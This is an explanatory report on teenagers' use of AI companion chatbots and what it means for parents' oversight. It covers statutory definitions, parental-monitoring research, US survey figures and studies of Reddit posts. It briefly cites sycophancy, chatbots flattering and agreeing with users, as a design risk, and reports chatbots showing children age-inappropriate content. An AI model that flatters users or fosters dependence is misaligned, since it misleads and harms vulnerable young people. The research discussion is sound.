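# AI companions and parents' oversight of teenagers' relationships

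## AI companions and the parts of parental oversight

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Companies sell some chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, for this purpose. People also form these relationships with general assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they may have first used for something else, such as homework. Teenagers (aged 13 to 17) use both kinds as companions, and some parents, lawyers and lawmakers argue that chatbot companies are taking control of young people's emotional and romantic lives away from families.

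Most conversations between teenagers and AI companions are unremarkable. For example, a 15-year-old quarrels with her best friend, cannot sleep, and at two in the morning tells a chatbot what happened. It immediately replies with sympathy, asks what the friend said next, and suggests how to raise the matter at school. She feels better and goes to sleep, and no adult will ever know about the conversation. Twenty years ago she might have written in a diary, texted another friend or lain awake, and her parents would probably not have known about that either. Whether they have lost any oversight depends on what they could have known and done before, and on what role the chatbot plays in her life.

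### What counts as an AI companion

The narrowest definition of an AI companion depends on how the product is marketed. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), defines a companion chatbot as one designed and marketed specifically for emotional support or social interaction, and contrasts it with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. JCOTS concludes that this distinction is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying language model and from design features such as sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), and a general assistant can have all of these.

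California instead defines companion chatbots by what they can do. Its two companion chatbot statutes, of 2025 and 2026, cover any AI system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) interprets this as covering any chatbot that can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user prompts it to, whatever its designers intended, and so probably some general-purpose chatbots. How much memory the definition requires is less clear than this interpretation suggests. Unlike New York's 2025 law, California's definition doesn't mention a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or send unsolicited prompts, which makes it slightly broader, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

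Defining AI companions by use gives different answers from defining them by marketing or by capability, as California does. For example, a boy might rely on ChatGPT for chemistry homework and, after his parents separate, start talking to it about them most nights. Judged by its marketing, ChatGPT is a general assistant throughout. Under California's definition, it is probably a companion chatbot throughout, even when he uses it for homework, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do. Judged by use, it becomes an AI companion at some point after the separation, though nobody, including the boy, could say exactly when.

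Role-play is harder to classify. A girl on Character.AI might write an adventure with the hero of a fantasy series. JCOTS counts Character.AI among the services that companies market for social purposes, so every session meets the marketing test. Every session very likely meets California's test too, although the state's exemption for certain video game bots might cover a similar hero inside a game. Under a test based on use, one adventure is only a game, but the hero is her AI companion if she keeps returning to confide in him or to be his girlfriend, even if both stay in character.

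A shop's service bot that tracks parcels and handles returns is not a companion chatbot on any sensible reading. Still, while California's 2025 bill awaited the governor's signature, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill's definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. The statute exempts customer service bots. For bots that are not exempt, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that purpose does not determine whether they are companion chatbots.

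How a chatbot is used is the right test of whether it counts as an AI companion when the question is about families, because what a parent faces depends on what the child is doing with it. It is a poor test for a statute, because a legislature has to tell companies in advance which of them have duties, and no company can know in advance which customers will fall in love with its chatbot. As a result, the term "AI companion" often refers to different things in surveys and in laws.

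### Four powers over a relationship

Parental oversight here means four powers over a child's relationships: to know about them, to allow or refuse the other party, to step in, and to guide. All four apply when a 15-year-old girl starts going out with a boy in her year.

Parents may learn about their daughter's relationship with a boy from her, her brother, the boy's mother or each other. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that teenagers sometimes confide in only one parent. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies that followed teenagers over time, also lists neighbours and teachers as sources.

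A girl's parents can admit her boyfriend by inviting him to supper, or keep him out by refusing sleepovers and late evenings. His parents have the same power over her. But keeping people out works badly, at least with friends. In a study of Swedish teenagers that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, parents who voiced disapproval of their children's friends made children in middle adolescence more likely to befriend a delinquent peer. Among older teenagers, disapproval weakened the influence of delinquent friends on those who were already offending more, but strengthened it on the rest.

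If a teenage girl's boyfriend passes her photographs around, her parents can step in by calling his parents, going to the school, fetching her from a party or contacting the police. Her friends may be the first to raise the alarm. Guidance is slower, and her parents give it by talking with her about what she should expect from someone who loves her and by setting an example. It also influences her boyfriend, who eats at their table, wants them to like him and learns what they won't tolerate.

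Guilamo-Ramos, Jaccard and Dittus, in *Introduction*, the opening of an edited volume on parental monitoring, divide oversight a little differently, into the expectations parents set, the ways they check on behaviour, and the ways they encourage or enforce compliance. These correspond roughly to guiding, knowing and stepping in. The scheme has no separate category for admitting or excluding someone, because it concerns the teenager's conduct, whereas a relationship involves another party whom parents can also accept, refuse or talk to. Much of parents' power over a boyfriend comes from dealing with him and the people around him. A chatbot has no mother or form teacher for parents to contact, and nobody at school has seen it with the teenager.

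### What parents do about media

Researchers who study children and media call what parents do about a child's media use parental mediation, and they sort it into four kinds. Restriction means setting limits, such as no phone in the bedroom after ten or no account on a particular app. Instruction means talking about the medium, for instance about why a chatbot agrees so readily. Supervision means checking on the child's use by glancing at the screen or reading a usage report. Co-use means using the medium together, as when a father and daughter ask a chatbot questions.

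Television programmes were separate from a child's relationships, but an AI companion is itself the other party in one. Parents who block a companion app therefore end the relationship, at least on that device and until the teenager finds another app. Taking away a girl's phone closes only one channel to her boyfriend, because she can still see him at school. Parents may therefore have more power to end a relationship with a chatbot than one with a boy, provided they know about it. Co-use suffers most, because a teenager may be glad to invent a story with a chatbot while her mother watches, but she will not talk to it about her mother in front of her.

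### How parents come to know

Psychologists usually measured parental monitoring by asking teenagers how much their parents "REALLY know" about their activities and whereabouts. This measured what parents knew but not how they learned it. For decades, psychologists assumed that parents knew because they monitored their children by asking, checking and setting rules.

In *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (Child Development, 2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, two psychologists in Sweden, separated what parents know from how they learn it. They surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and measured parental knowledge and three possible sources of it: disclosure (what teenagers themselves tell their parents), solicitation (parents' questions) and control (rules that require teenagers to report their plans and whereabouts). Parents' knowledge came mainly from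 disclosure. Disclosure was also the source most closely linked to delinquency, whether measured as general norm-breaking or contact with the police, according to a Swedish summary, *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001). Because the data came from a single point in time, they could not show whether openness keeps teenagers out of trouble or whether teenagers in trouble stop talking.

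The main finding has held up. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that in the United States, Chile and the Philippines, parents knew things when their children revealed them, and those who tried to monitor did not always learn anything. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011), which surveyed 2,941 adolescents every year from grade 9 to grade 12, also found that disclosure predicted parental knowledge and monitoring did not, although parental control directly deterred problem behaviour. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* reports that parents also tend to overestimate how much they know and how much their children tell them.

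Stattin and Kerr described their scale as a measure of voluntary disclosure, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one of its questions asked about telling things spontaneously. In *What parents don't know and how it may affect their children*, Frijns, Keijsers and colleagues (2010) found a larger flaw. The scale combines three questions about telling, for example about school and friends, with two about hiding, for example what the teenager does at night and at weekends. Frijns and colleagues followed 309 Dutch adolescents for four years from an average age of 13 and scored the two sets of questions separately. Secrecy predicted later delinquency and, in early adolescence, later depression, while telling predicted neither. They argue that keeping a secret takes effort and vigilance, while merely not mentioning something takes none.

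Asking also predicted what parents knew, as did children's disclosure and parental control, in a study of 550 Swedish parents and their children by Kapetanovic et al. (2018). It is doubtful, though, that asking leads a child to tell more later. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, which covers several countries, found that teenagers whose parents asked more also told them more at the time, but that asking did not predict later disclosure once the researchers accounted for other parenting practices.

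In the most recent challenge, *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that most parental knowledge comes from disclosure but dispute that monitoring works only by producing knowledge. A teenager whose phone shares its location may stay away from certain places even if her parents never open the app. In the three studies they could find that tested the point, knowledge accounted for between 6% and 34% of the association between monitoring and how well teenagers were doing. The evidence is weaker than those percentages make it look, because monitoring had a statistically significant effect apart from knowledge in only four of sixteen tests, and in two of those it was associated with more substance use. In a later project of Kerr's own, more monitoring did not predict less delinquency over time either. Kerr (2005), in *Bortom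 föräldraskap* ("Beyond Parenthood"), found instead that parents reacted to difficult behaviour at home by monitoring less and withdrawing emotionally.

All of this research is about friends, free time and whereabouts, so extending it to chatbots takes some guesswork. If parents know mostly what their children choose to tell them, a chatbot need not leave them knowing less, because they were never watching closely. It would matter if teenagers stopped confiding in a parent and confided only in the chatbot, or if they worked to hide the relationship. The girl with the quarrel has probably done neither. She has not mentioned a conversation, which is not a warning sign according to the findings of Frijns and colleagues. A boy who deletes his messages every morning seems to be hiding the relationship, which would be more worrying.

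### What had already changed

Parental oversight was shrinking long before chatbots. When cars became common in the 1920s, American couples could leave the parlour, where a parent sat within earshot. The telephone let them talk without visiting, at first on a household line that anyone might overhear and much later on mobile phones that they took to bed. Social media added friends from other towns whom no parent had met. Parents' working hours matter too. One chapter in the volume that Guilamo-Ramos and colleagues edited covers the obstacles to monitoring children after school while parents are at work.

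Oversight also shrinks as children grow up. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, which pooled studies from 2000 to 2015, found that parental control fell by about 0.40 standard deviations over the course of the studies, parental knowledge by 0.25 and disclosure by 0.15, while secrecy rose by 0.19. These shifts are small to moderate, and chatbots did not cause them.

Some technology has increased parents' oversight. Hertog et al. write in a paper for the British Academy that parents increasingly rely on automated methods to gather information about their children. A mother can now see her son's location on a map, which no parent could do in 1975. A fair assessment of whether AI companions erode oversight has to compare a teenager's relationship with a chatbot to one the same teenager might have with another teenager today, mostly on a private phone.

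### The claim in five steps

The argument that chatbots move control over young people's relationships from families to companies holds only if five claims are all true.

1. Parents had these powers, if only in the reduced form that phones and growing up had left them.

2. Many teenagers now have relationships with chatbots. Counting teenagers who use chatbots does not establish this, since most of what they do there may be homework.

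3. Parents can know less and do less about these relationships than about human ones. The answer may differ from one power to another, as blocking an app shows.

4. Companies hold the powers that parents lose. Parents can lose a power without anyone else gaining it: when a couple drove off in 1925, the carmaker did not hear what they said. A chatbot company receives the whole conversation and decides how its product will answer.

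5. Teenagers or their families are worse off, or someone has wronged them. A parent might have a fair grievance against a company even though the child came to no harm, and a child might do well with a confidant whom the parents would never have allowed.

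## How many teenagers use AI companions and how much parents know

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI companions range from about one in ten to nearly three in four, mostly because researchers asked different questions. Some asked teenagers whether they had ever used a certain kind of chatbot, while others asked what they had used one for. Only answers to the second question show whether a teenager has anything like a relationship with a chatbot, and they mostly give much lower figures.

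### Why the surveys disagree

The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025 for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children and technology. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, report that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one every day. Common Sense Media, which supports a legal ban on AI companions for minors, based the title of its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), on the 72% figure.

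Before they answered, the teenagers read a definition of AI companions as digital friends or characters that people can text or talk with whenever they want, "designed to have conversations that feel personal and meaningful". The examples were Character.AI and Replika. ChatGPT and Claude also counted if a teenager used them as companions, but homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions did not. This comes close to defining AI companions by how they are used. But the teenagers were asked only how often they interacted with AI companions, so each had to judge which conversations counted. A boy who had once asked ChatGPT whether a girl in his class liked him could reasonably have counted that conversation or left it out.

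Robb suspected the figure was too high. Klein (2025) reports in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused AI companions with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, though he still thought many were probably using companions.

The same survey also asked teenagers how they used or viewed AI companions, and they could pick several answers. Of all the teenagers, 46% saw AI companions as a tool or program. A third picked at least one social use: 18% practised conversation or social skills, 12% sought emotional or mental health support, 12% role-played, 9% had a friend or best friend, and 8% had romantic or flirtatious interactions. Practising small talk or playing a fantasy character doesn't amount to a relationship, but support, friendship and romance might. Between 12% and 29% of teenagers picked at least one of those three,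 depending on how much the answers overlapped.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers from the autumn of 2025. The questions covered chatbots in general, and 64% of the teenagers had used one. The most common purposes were finding information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and fun (47%). Only 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, and both figures include teenagers who did so just once. The 12% matches Robb and Mann's figure for emotional or mental health support, although the questions differed and the surveys were five months apart.

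Researchers at RAND, a research institute, and elsewhere surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The question concerned advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), so it would cover everyday worries such as nerves before a driving test.

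The RAND sample also included adults. After adjustment for other characteristics, respondents aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of having sought such advice compared with 12- to 14-year-olds, so the share among teenagers under 18 is probably below the overall 19.2%. Of those who had sought advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. The clearest sign of growth is that a similar RAND survey a year earlier found 13.1% had sought advice.

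Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found a much higher rate of personal use. The 1,204 respondents were aged 9 to 17 and answered in March 2026. Of these children, 86% had used AI, which the survey defined to include search engine summaries and the writing assistant Grammarly. Two-thirds had used a chatbot. Of those who had used AI, 37%, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of the children who had done so, or about 8% of all the children, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did.

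The 32% figure is probably so far above Pew's 12% because more children were confiding in chatbots by the spring and because the question behind it covers more. A girl who asks a chatbot how to handle a row over a group project is asking about a personal problem, but she may not think of the answer as emotional support.

Small differences between surveys are not reliable evidence of trends. In one survey, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot as of March 2026. In a later survey from the same organisation, of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, the figure for 9- to 12-year-olds was just under half, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Children are unlikely to have given up chatbots between the two surveys. The later one seems to have covered only AI use in free time, which would leave out much of their use at school.

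In the newer survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, but only 11% of those who used it enjoyed it "a lot". Of all the children surveyed, 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that most young users are attached to chatbots, although a teenager can rely on something without enjoying it much.

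The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, found more personal use than anyone else. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% of the 5,500 students in the charity's survey had used a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also for company or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. But the students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those schools may differ from others.

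Jed's category is also very wide. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and his grades would be fine. He would count in Jed's figure and in RAND's, and perhaps in Pew's, though few people would say on that evidence that he has a relationship with ChatGPT.

Some surveys may also miss relationships because they reach teenagers through their parents. Pew's pollsters did this, and so did the polling firm SSRS in March 2026, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). A girl who hides a chatbot boyfriend from her parents may not mention him in a survey that her mother passed on to her.

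All the figures here come from the United States and may not hold elsewhere. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital has also surveyed teenagers in Brazil and France, but the large national surveys that lawyers, journalists and lawmakers quote are American.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
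| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Uses one as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21 | Ever used a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| The Jed Foundation | Oct 2025–April 2026 | 5,500 students in enrolled schools | Uses chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or in distress | Nearly two-thirds |
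| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% |

### Romantic relationships and the "friend" question

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which campaigns for digital rights, describes a survey of 1,030 American students in grades 9 to 12 conducted between June and August 2025. CDT asked whether "they or a friend of theirs" had had back-and-forth conversations with AI for various purposes during the school year. For a romantic relationship, 19% said yes, compared with 42% for friendship or companionship and 42% for mental health support. The 19% figure is often quoted as one in five high school students having had a romantic relationship with AI, but it includes students who were reporting on a friend.

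Some news coverage has left out that the one-in-five figure includes students who only know someone who has had a romantic relationship with AI. The full headline of Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) adds "or knows someone who has", but Government Technology reported that nearly one in five students had used AI to form a romantic relationship themselves.

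Teenagers may find it easier to give an embarrassing answer about their friends than about themselves, but their answers don't show how many people are involved. If one boy has a chatbot girlfriend, the survey could count one yes or half a dozen, depending on how many of his friends know about her and took the survey.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the range, though it is only an illustration because CDT did not ask how many friends the students had in mind. It assumes that each student answers for herself and five friends and knows the truth about all six, and that friends are no more alike in this respect than strangers. If *p* is the share of students who have had a romantic relationship with AI, the chance that none of the six has had one is (1 − *p*)⁶, so the chance of a yes is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶. Setting this equal to 0.19 gives *p* = 1 − 0.81^(1/6), or about 3.5%.

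The answer depends heavily on the number of friends. With one friend instead of five, *p* is 10%, and with ten friends it is about 1.9%.

If friends are instead completely alike, so that either everyone in a group has had such a relationship or nobody has, asking about friends adds nothing and *p* is the full 19%. The survey can't support a higher figure if students answered truthfully, because everyone who has had such a relationship would have said yes.

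The truth is probably between these extremes. Friends tend to resemble each other, and CDT's results suggest that romantic use is unevenly spread. The figure was 9% among students whose schools used AI in few ways or none, and 32% where schools used it in many. Students also don't know everything about their friends, so they are in effect answering for fewer people, which raises the estimate. Gossip and jokes would lower it, because some students would be reporting relationships that never existed.

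Robb and Mann's survey is a useful check because it asked teenagers only about themselves. It found that 8% used AI companions for "romantic or flirtatious interactions". Flirting once with a character on Character.AI would count, so the share who have had what they would call a relationship is probably smaller, unless many teenagers were too embarrassed to answer honestly. A share of 8% or less would still mean a student or two in a typical class, but that is less than half of what the headlines suggest.

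The same calculation for friendship or companionship turns CDT's 42% into about 8.7%, close to the 9% in Robb and Mann's survey who used an AI companion as a friend or best friend. The match is partly luck, because the choice of five friends was arbitrary, but it shows that the two surveys could both be right even though they seem to disagree widely.

### What teenagers tell chatbots instead of people

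Of the 758 teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who used AI companions, 80% spent more time with their friends, online or in person, than with AI companions, 13% spent about the same, and 6% spent less. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 67% found conversations with AI companions less satisfying than conversations with real-life friends, and 10% found them more satisfying.

Parents might worry more that a third of users had at some point taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person. About half of these had done so once or twice, and only 4% of users, or about 3% of all teenagers, did so frequently. Twelve percent of users said one reason they used AI companions was that they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family.

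The researchers asked about talking to AI "instead of a real person", but not which person. A boy who tells a chatbot that he was sick at a party might otherwise have told his best friend, his father or nobody. The chatbot replaces a conversation with his father only if the boy would otherwise have told him, and none of these surveys can show whether he would have.

In the March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first with a question about their health or body. 73% chose a trusted adult and 12% a chatbot, but among those who used AI every day, 27% would go to the chatbot first. In CDT's survey, 38% of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents, which doesn't mean they talk to AI more often. Plenty of teenagers have always found a diary easier to talk to than a parent, but a chatbot, unlike a diary, can reply and suggest what to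 do next.

### What parents know

*What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of parents in the same Pew survey said their teenager used chatbots, as far as they knew. Another 18% said their teenager didn't, and about three in ten weren't sure. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots.

The difference is 13 percentage points, so at least 13 of every 64 teenagers who used chatbots, or about one in five, had a parent who said no or wasn't sure. The proportion is higher if some of the parents who said yes were wrong. These figures cover chatbot use of any kind, including homework, so a mother who knows that her son uses ChatGPT for chemistry counts as informed even if he also talks to it most nights about his parents' divorce.

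Most parents would object to that second use. About eight in ten were comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot to look for information, but fewer than a third were comfortable with casual conversation and only 18% with emotional support or advice. Three in ten parents in lower-income households would accept emotional support from a chatbot, a larger share than in better-off households. The reason isn't clear from the survey, but families who can't afford a therapist may be more open to this use.

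In Pew's data, 12% of teenagers have gone to a chatbot for emotional support and most parents would refuse permission, so some teenagers are almost certainly doing something their parents would not allow. The number is uncertain because Pew hasn't published how parents' and teenagers' answers match up within each family. In principle, all of these teenagers could have parents among the 18% who accept it, though that would be a remarkable coincidence.

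Parents who talk to their children about chatbots have a better chance of finding out about their use. Just over half of the parents in Pew's survey had ever done so, and about four in ten never had. In the March 2026 survey, a similar share of children, 44%, said that no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. These questions cover any conversation at any time, so one warning about cheating at school might be enough for a yes. In a 2026 study by Liu, Wang and Yip, only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months.

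According to research on parental knowledge, what teenagers tell adults matters more than what parents ask. RAND has the most direct evidence on what young people disclose. Of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, including friends. They made up about 12% of everyone surveyed.

This is less alarming than it sounds, partly because some of these young people were adults whose parents would not expect to know. Not mentioning something is also different from hiding it, and hiding is what predicts trouble. Nobody asked, for comparison, how many young people told anyone about writing in a diary or searching the web for advice. McBain and colleagues also found that people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot. This means many chatbot users are not avoiding adults altogether.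 Even so, parents who rely on being told will usually not hear about it.

The results are similar when something goes wrong. In the March 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had been shown or told something that they felt "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age". Of these children, 33% had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, 53% had not and 14% preferred not to say. Only about 140 children answered this question, so the true share who told an adult could easily be a quarter or two-fifths. In Robb and Mann's survey, 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something an AI companion said or did. That is double the 17%, probably because a remark can make a teenager uncomfortable without being unsuitable for her age.

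In a CDT survey, about two-thirds of students and two-thirds of parents agreed that parents have no idea how their children are interacting with AI. The statement is about parents in general, so a parent could agree with it and still think they know how their own child uses AI.

CDT also found that 31% of students who talk to AI for personal reasons do so on a device, tool or software that their school provides. A parent who blocks an app on a teenager's phone may not be able to block it on a school laptop. Laird, one of the report's authors, told Michigan Public that schools frequently run monitoring software on the devices they issue. A school may therefore know about a student's conversation with AI when her parents don't.

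### Parents' and teenagers' accounts on Reddit

Pew asked parents whether their teenager used chatbots, but not what they used them for. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared what parents and teenagers write on Reddit about particular uses.

The researchers collected every post, about 3.2 million in total, from January 2023 to mid-July 2026 in eight Reddit forums, six for parents (such as r/Parenting and r/daddit) and two for teenagers (r/teenagers and r/TeenagersButBetter). After removing deleted, duplicate and very short posts, they searched the rest for the names of chatbots and for words such as "AI" and "bot", and found 10,780 posts. They then used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to pick out posts that named a companion app or described someone using any AI for company, venting, emotional support, role-play or therapy. This left 1,628 posts, 1,489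 from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parents'.

Three researchers read a sample of the posts and drew up 20 categories covering how young people use AI companions, the risks and benefits mentioned, and what parents do. GPT-5.4 then sorted all the posts, and a post could belong to several categories or none. The shares below are percentages of each group's posts.

| What the posts mention | Teenagers | Parents |
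|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Role-play or imaginative use | 16% | 17% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| AI replacing time with people as a risk | 9% | 9% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Teenagers wrote mostly about comfort and advice, while parents wrote mostly about sex. Teenagers wrote about romance and sex in a quarter of their posts, but rarely described it as a danger. They worried more about becoming dependent on chatbots. One had spent about forty hours over two days with a chatbot without sleeping or eating. Another wrote that they had no family to confide in, only themselves and ChatGPT.

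The parents' posts about romantic or sexual use tended to begin with something the parent had found, such as explicit messages on a son's phone. These parents seldom mentioned love or dating, which teenagers brought up repeatedly in their own posts. Some parents could not tell whether their child was talking to an AI or a real person.

Parents and teenagers have different worries even where the percentages match. Parents who wrote about AI replacing people feared that their child would take problems to a chatbot instead of a parent, who might say no. Teenagers described losing touch with friends and partners as well as parents. One no longer told parents or friends anything, "only ChatGPT".

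Berkane and colleagues attribute the contrast to what parents can notice from outside a conversation. A chatbot relationship may leave a trace elsewhere, as when a girl is still typing at three in the morning, or its content may stand out when a parent reads the messages, as sexual messages do. A long complaint about a fight with a friend leaves no such trace and looks like an ordinary conversation to a parent scrolling past. This would explain why parents mention dependence almost as often as teenagers do, sexual content far more often, and comfort hardly ever.

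Parents described restricting access in 39% of their posts, often by deleting an app they had just found. In 37% they supervised, mainly by reading messages, though one parent had realised that their daughter was deleting hers. In 32% they talked to the child, usually about sexual content. Only four posts described a parent using a chatbot with a child, and these children were all young.

The apps named in the posts also support the explanation. Parents and teenagers mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about equally often (22% and 20% of posts), but parents named companion apps about half as often as teenagers did (24% and 49%). PolyBuzz, a companion app, was an exception. It appeared in 11% of the parents' posts that named any product and 2% of the teenagers', and most of those parents had just found it on a child's phone. If parents had known about companion apps all along, they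 would probably have named them more often.

Comfort may also be missing from parents' posts because it didn't worry them, even if they had seen it. People post in parenting forums when something has alarmed them, as Berkane and colleagues acknowledge. A father who reads his son's messages and finds a sad conversation about a friend may be relieved and write nothing, whereas one who finds sexual messages posts to ask for help. Berkane and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yu and others in which parents rated single events, such as a mention of flirting, as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the posts cannot show how much each contributes.

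The parent sample is also small, at 139 posts, so 5% is only seven posts. Parents wrote about children of any age, including toddlers, and nearly all the benefits they mentioned concerned young or neurodivergent children. Both parents and teenagers chose to post, and users of two Reddit forums are not typical of teenagers in general. A post could qualify just by naming Character.AI, even if the writer was only complaining that the app was down. The percentages therefore describe what people write about, and they don't show that 25% of teenagers have romantic or sexual conversations with chatbots.

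The model sorted posts well in some categories and less well in others. Two of the researchers sorted 100 posts by hand and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sorters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.87 for romantic or sexual use and 0.85 for sexual content as a risk, but only 0.57 for emotional support as a benefit, the category with the gap of 27% to 5%. The model's errors in that category could change both percentages, but they would have to differ greatly between parents' and teenagers' posts to produce the whole gap.

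A survey could test the explanation by asking teenagers what they use chatbots for and asking their parents what they think their children use them for. Pew already surveys teenagers and parents in the same families, so it would only need to reword its questions about casual conversation and emotional support to ask parents what their child does, and publish how often parents' and teenagers' answers match.

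## How a chatbot becomes a confidant or romantic partner

A relationship with a chatbot often starts small. One young woman, revising for a final maths exam that she thought would decide whether she got into college, told a Replika chatbot that she was going to fail. Soon she was texting it every night after revising until she fell asleep, and she stopped playing video games and calling her friends. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed her and 15 others for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* about romances they had with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25.

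Most of the 16 participants said they lacked support from their families. Some had turned to a chatbot because they were lonely or stressed about exams, and others wanted a fantasy partner or had seen a companion app on TikTok. Their accounts are detailed, but the participants were young adults, and the researchers found them largely through online communities for users of AI companions.

### What makes a chatbot seem like someone

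Younger users describe similar experiences on Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 895,600 posts from 260 forums and searched them for words about attachment, distress and overuse. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then selected posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers. It also extracted relevant passages, and the researchers discarded any that did not match the original word for word. They used software to help sort the remaining 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, into 53 topics.

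In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's "teenager" labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled that way. Nobody checked the writers' real ages. Because the search looked for attachment and distress, the posts cannot show how common either is. The researchers paraphrased the posts they published to protect the writers.

Namvarpour and colleagues argue that contingent communication, relational continuity and perceived subjectivity together make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship. Older companions had only some of these features. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but cannot answer a reader. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, could answer but normally kept no lasting history with anyone.

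A chatbot's replies fit what the user has just written, which is called contingent communication, and they arrive at once, at any hour. One poster valued being able to get support without waiting for permission, an appointment or a person with time to talk. Asking for permission or making an appointment is also how a parent or school counsellor would have learned that something was wrong, so a teenager who turns to a chatbot instead may get support without either of them knowing.

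Relational continuity is the sense of a shared past, which depends on the companion's memory. In a 14-day trial described in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), one participant took a companion's recall of hobbies and a pet as proof that "It has a memory". When a companion's memory fails, users try to repair it. Teenagers on Reddit described reminding characters of forgotten facts and copying old conversations into new accounts. One of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed stopped telling his companion about arguments with his mother because he would have had to explain everything again.

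A chatbot's memory does not seem to be what creates the bond, at least early on. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about them. Feelings of closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. The rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster when the chatbot had a memory, but this effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

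In the first week, returning to talk with the chatbot seems to be enough to build closeness. The chatbot's memory may matter more later, since five days of paid conversation on set topics is very different from a year of nightly chats. Losing a shared past may also hurt more than gaining one helps.

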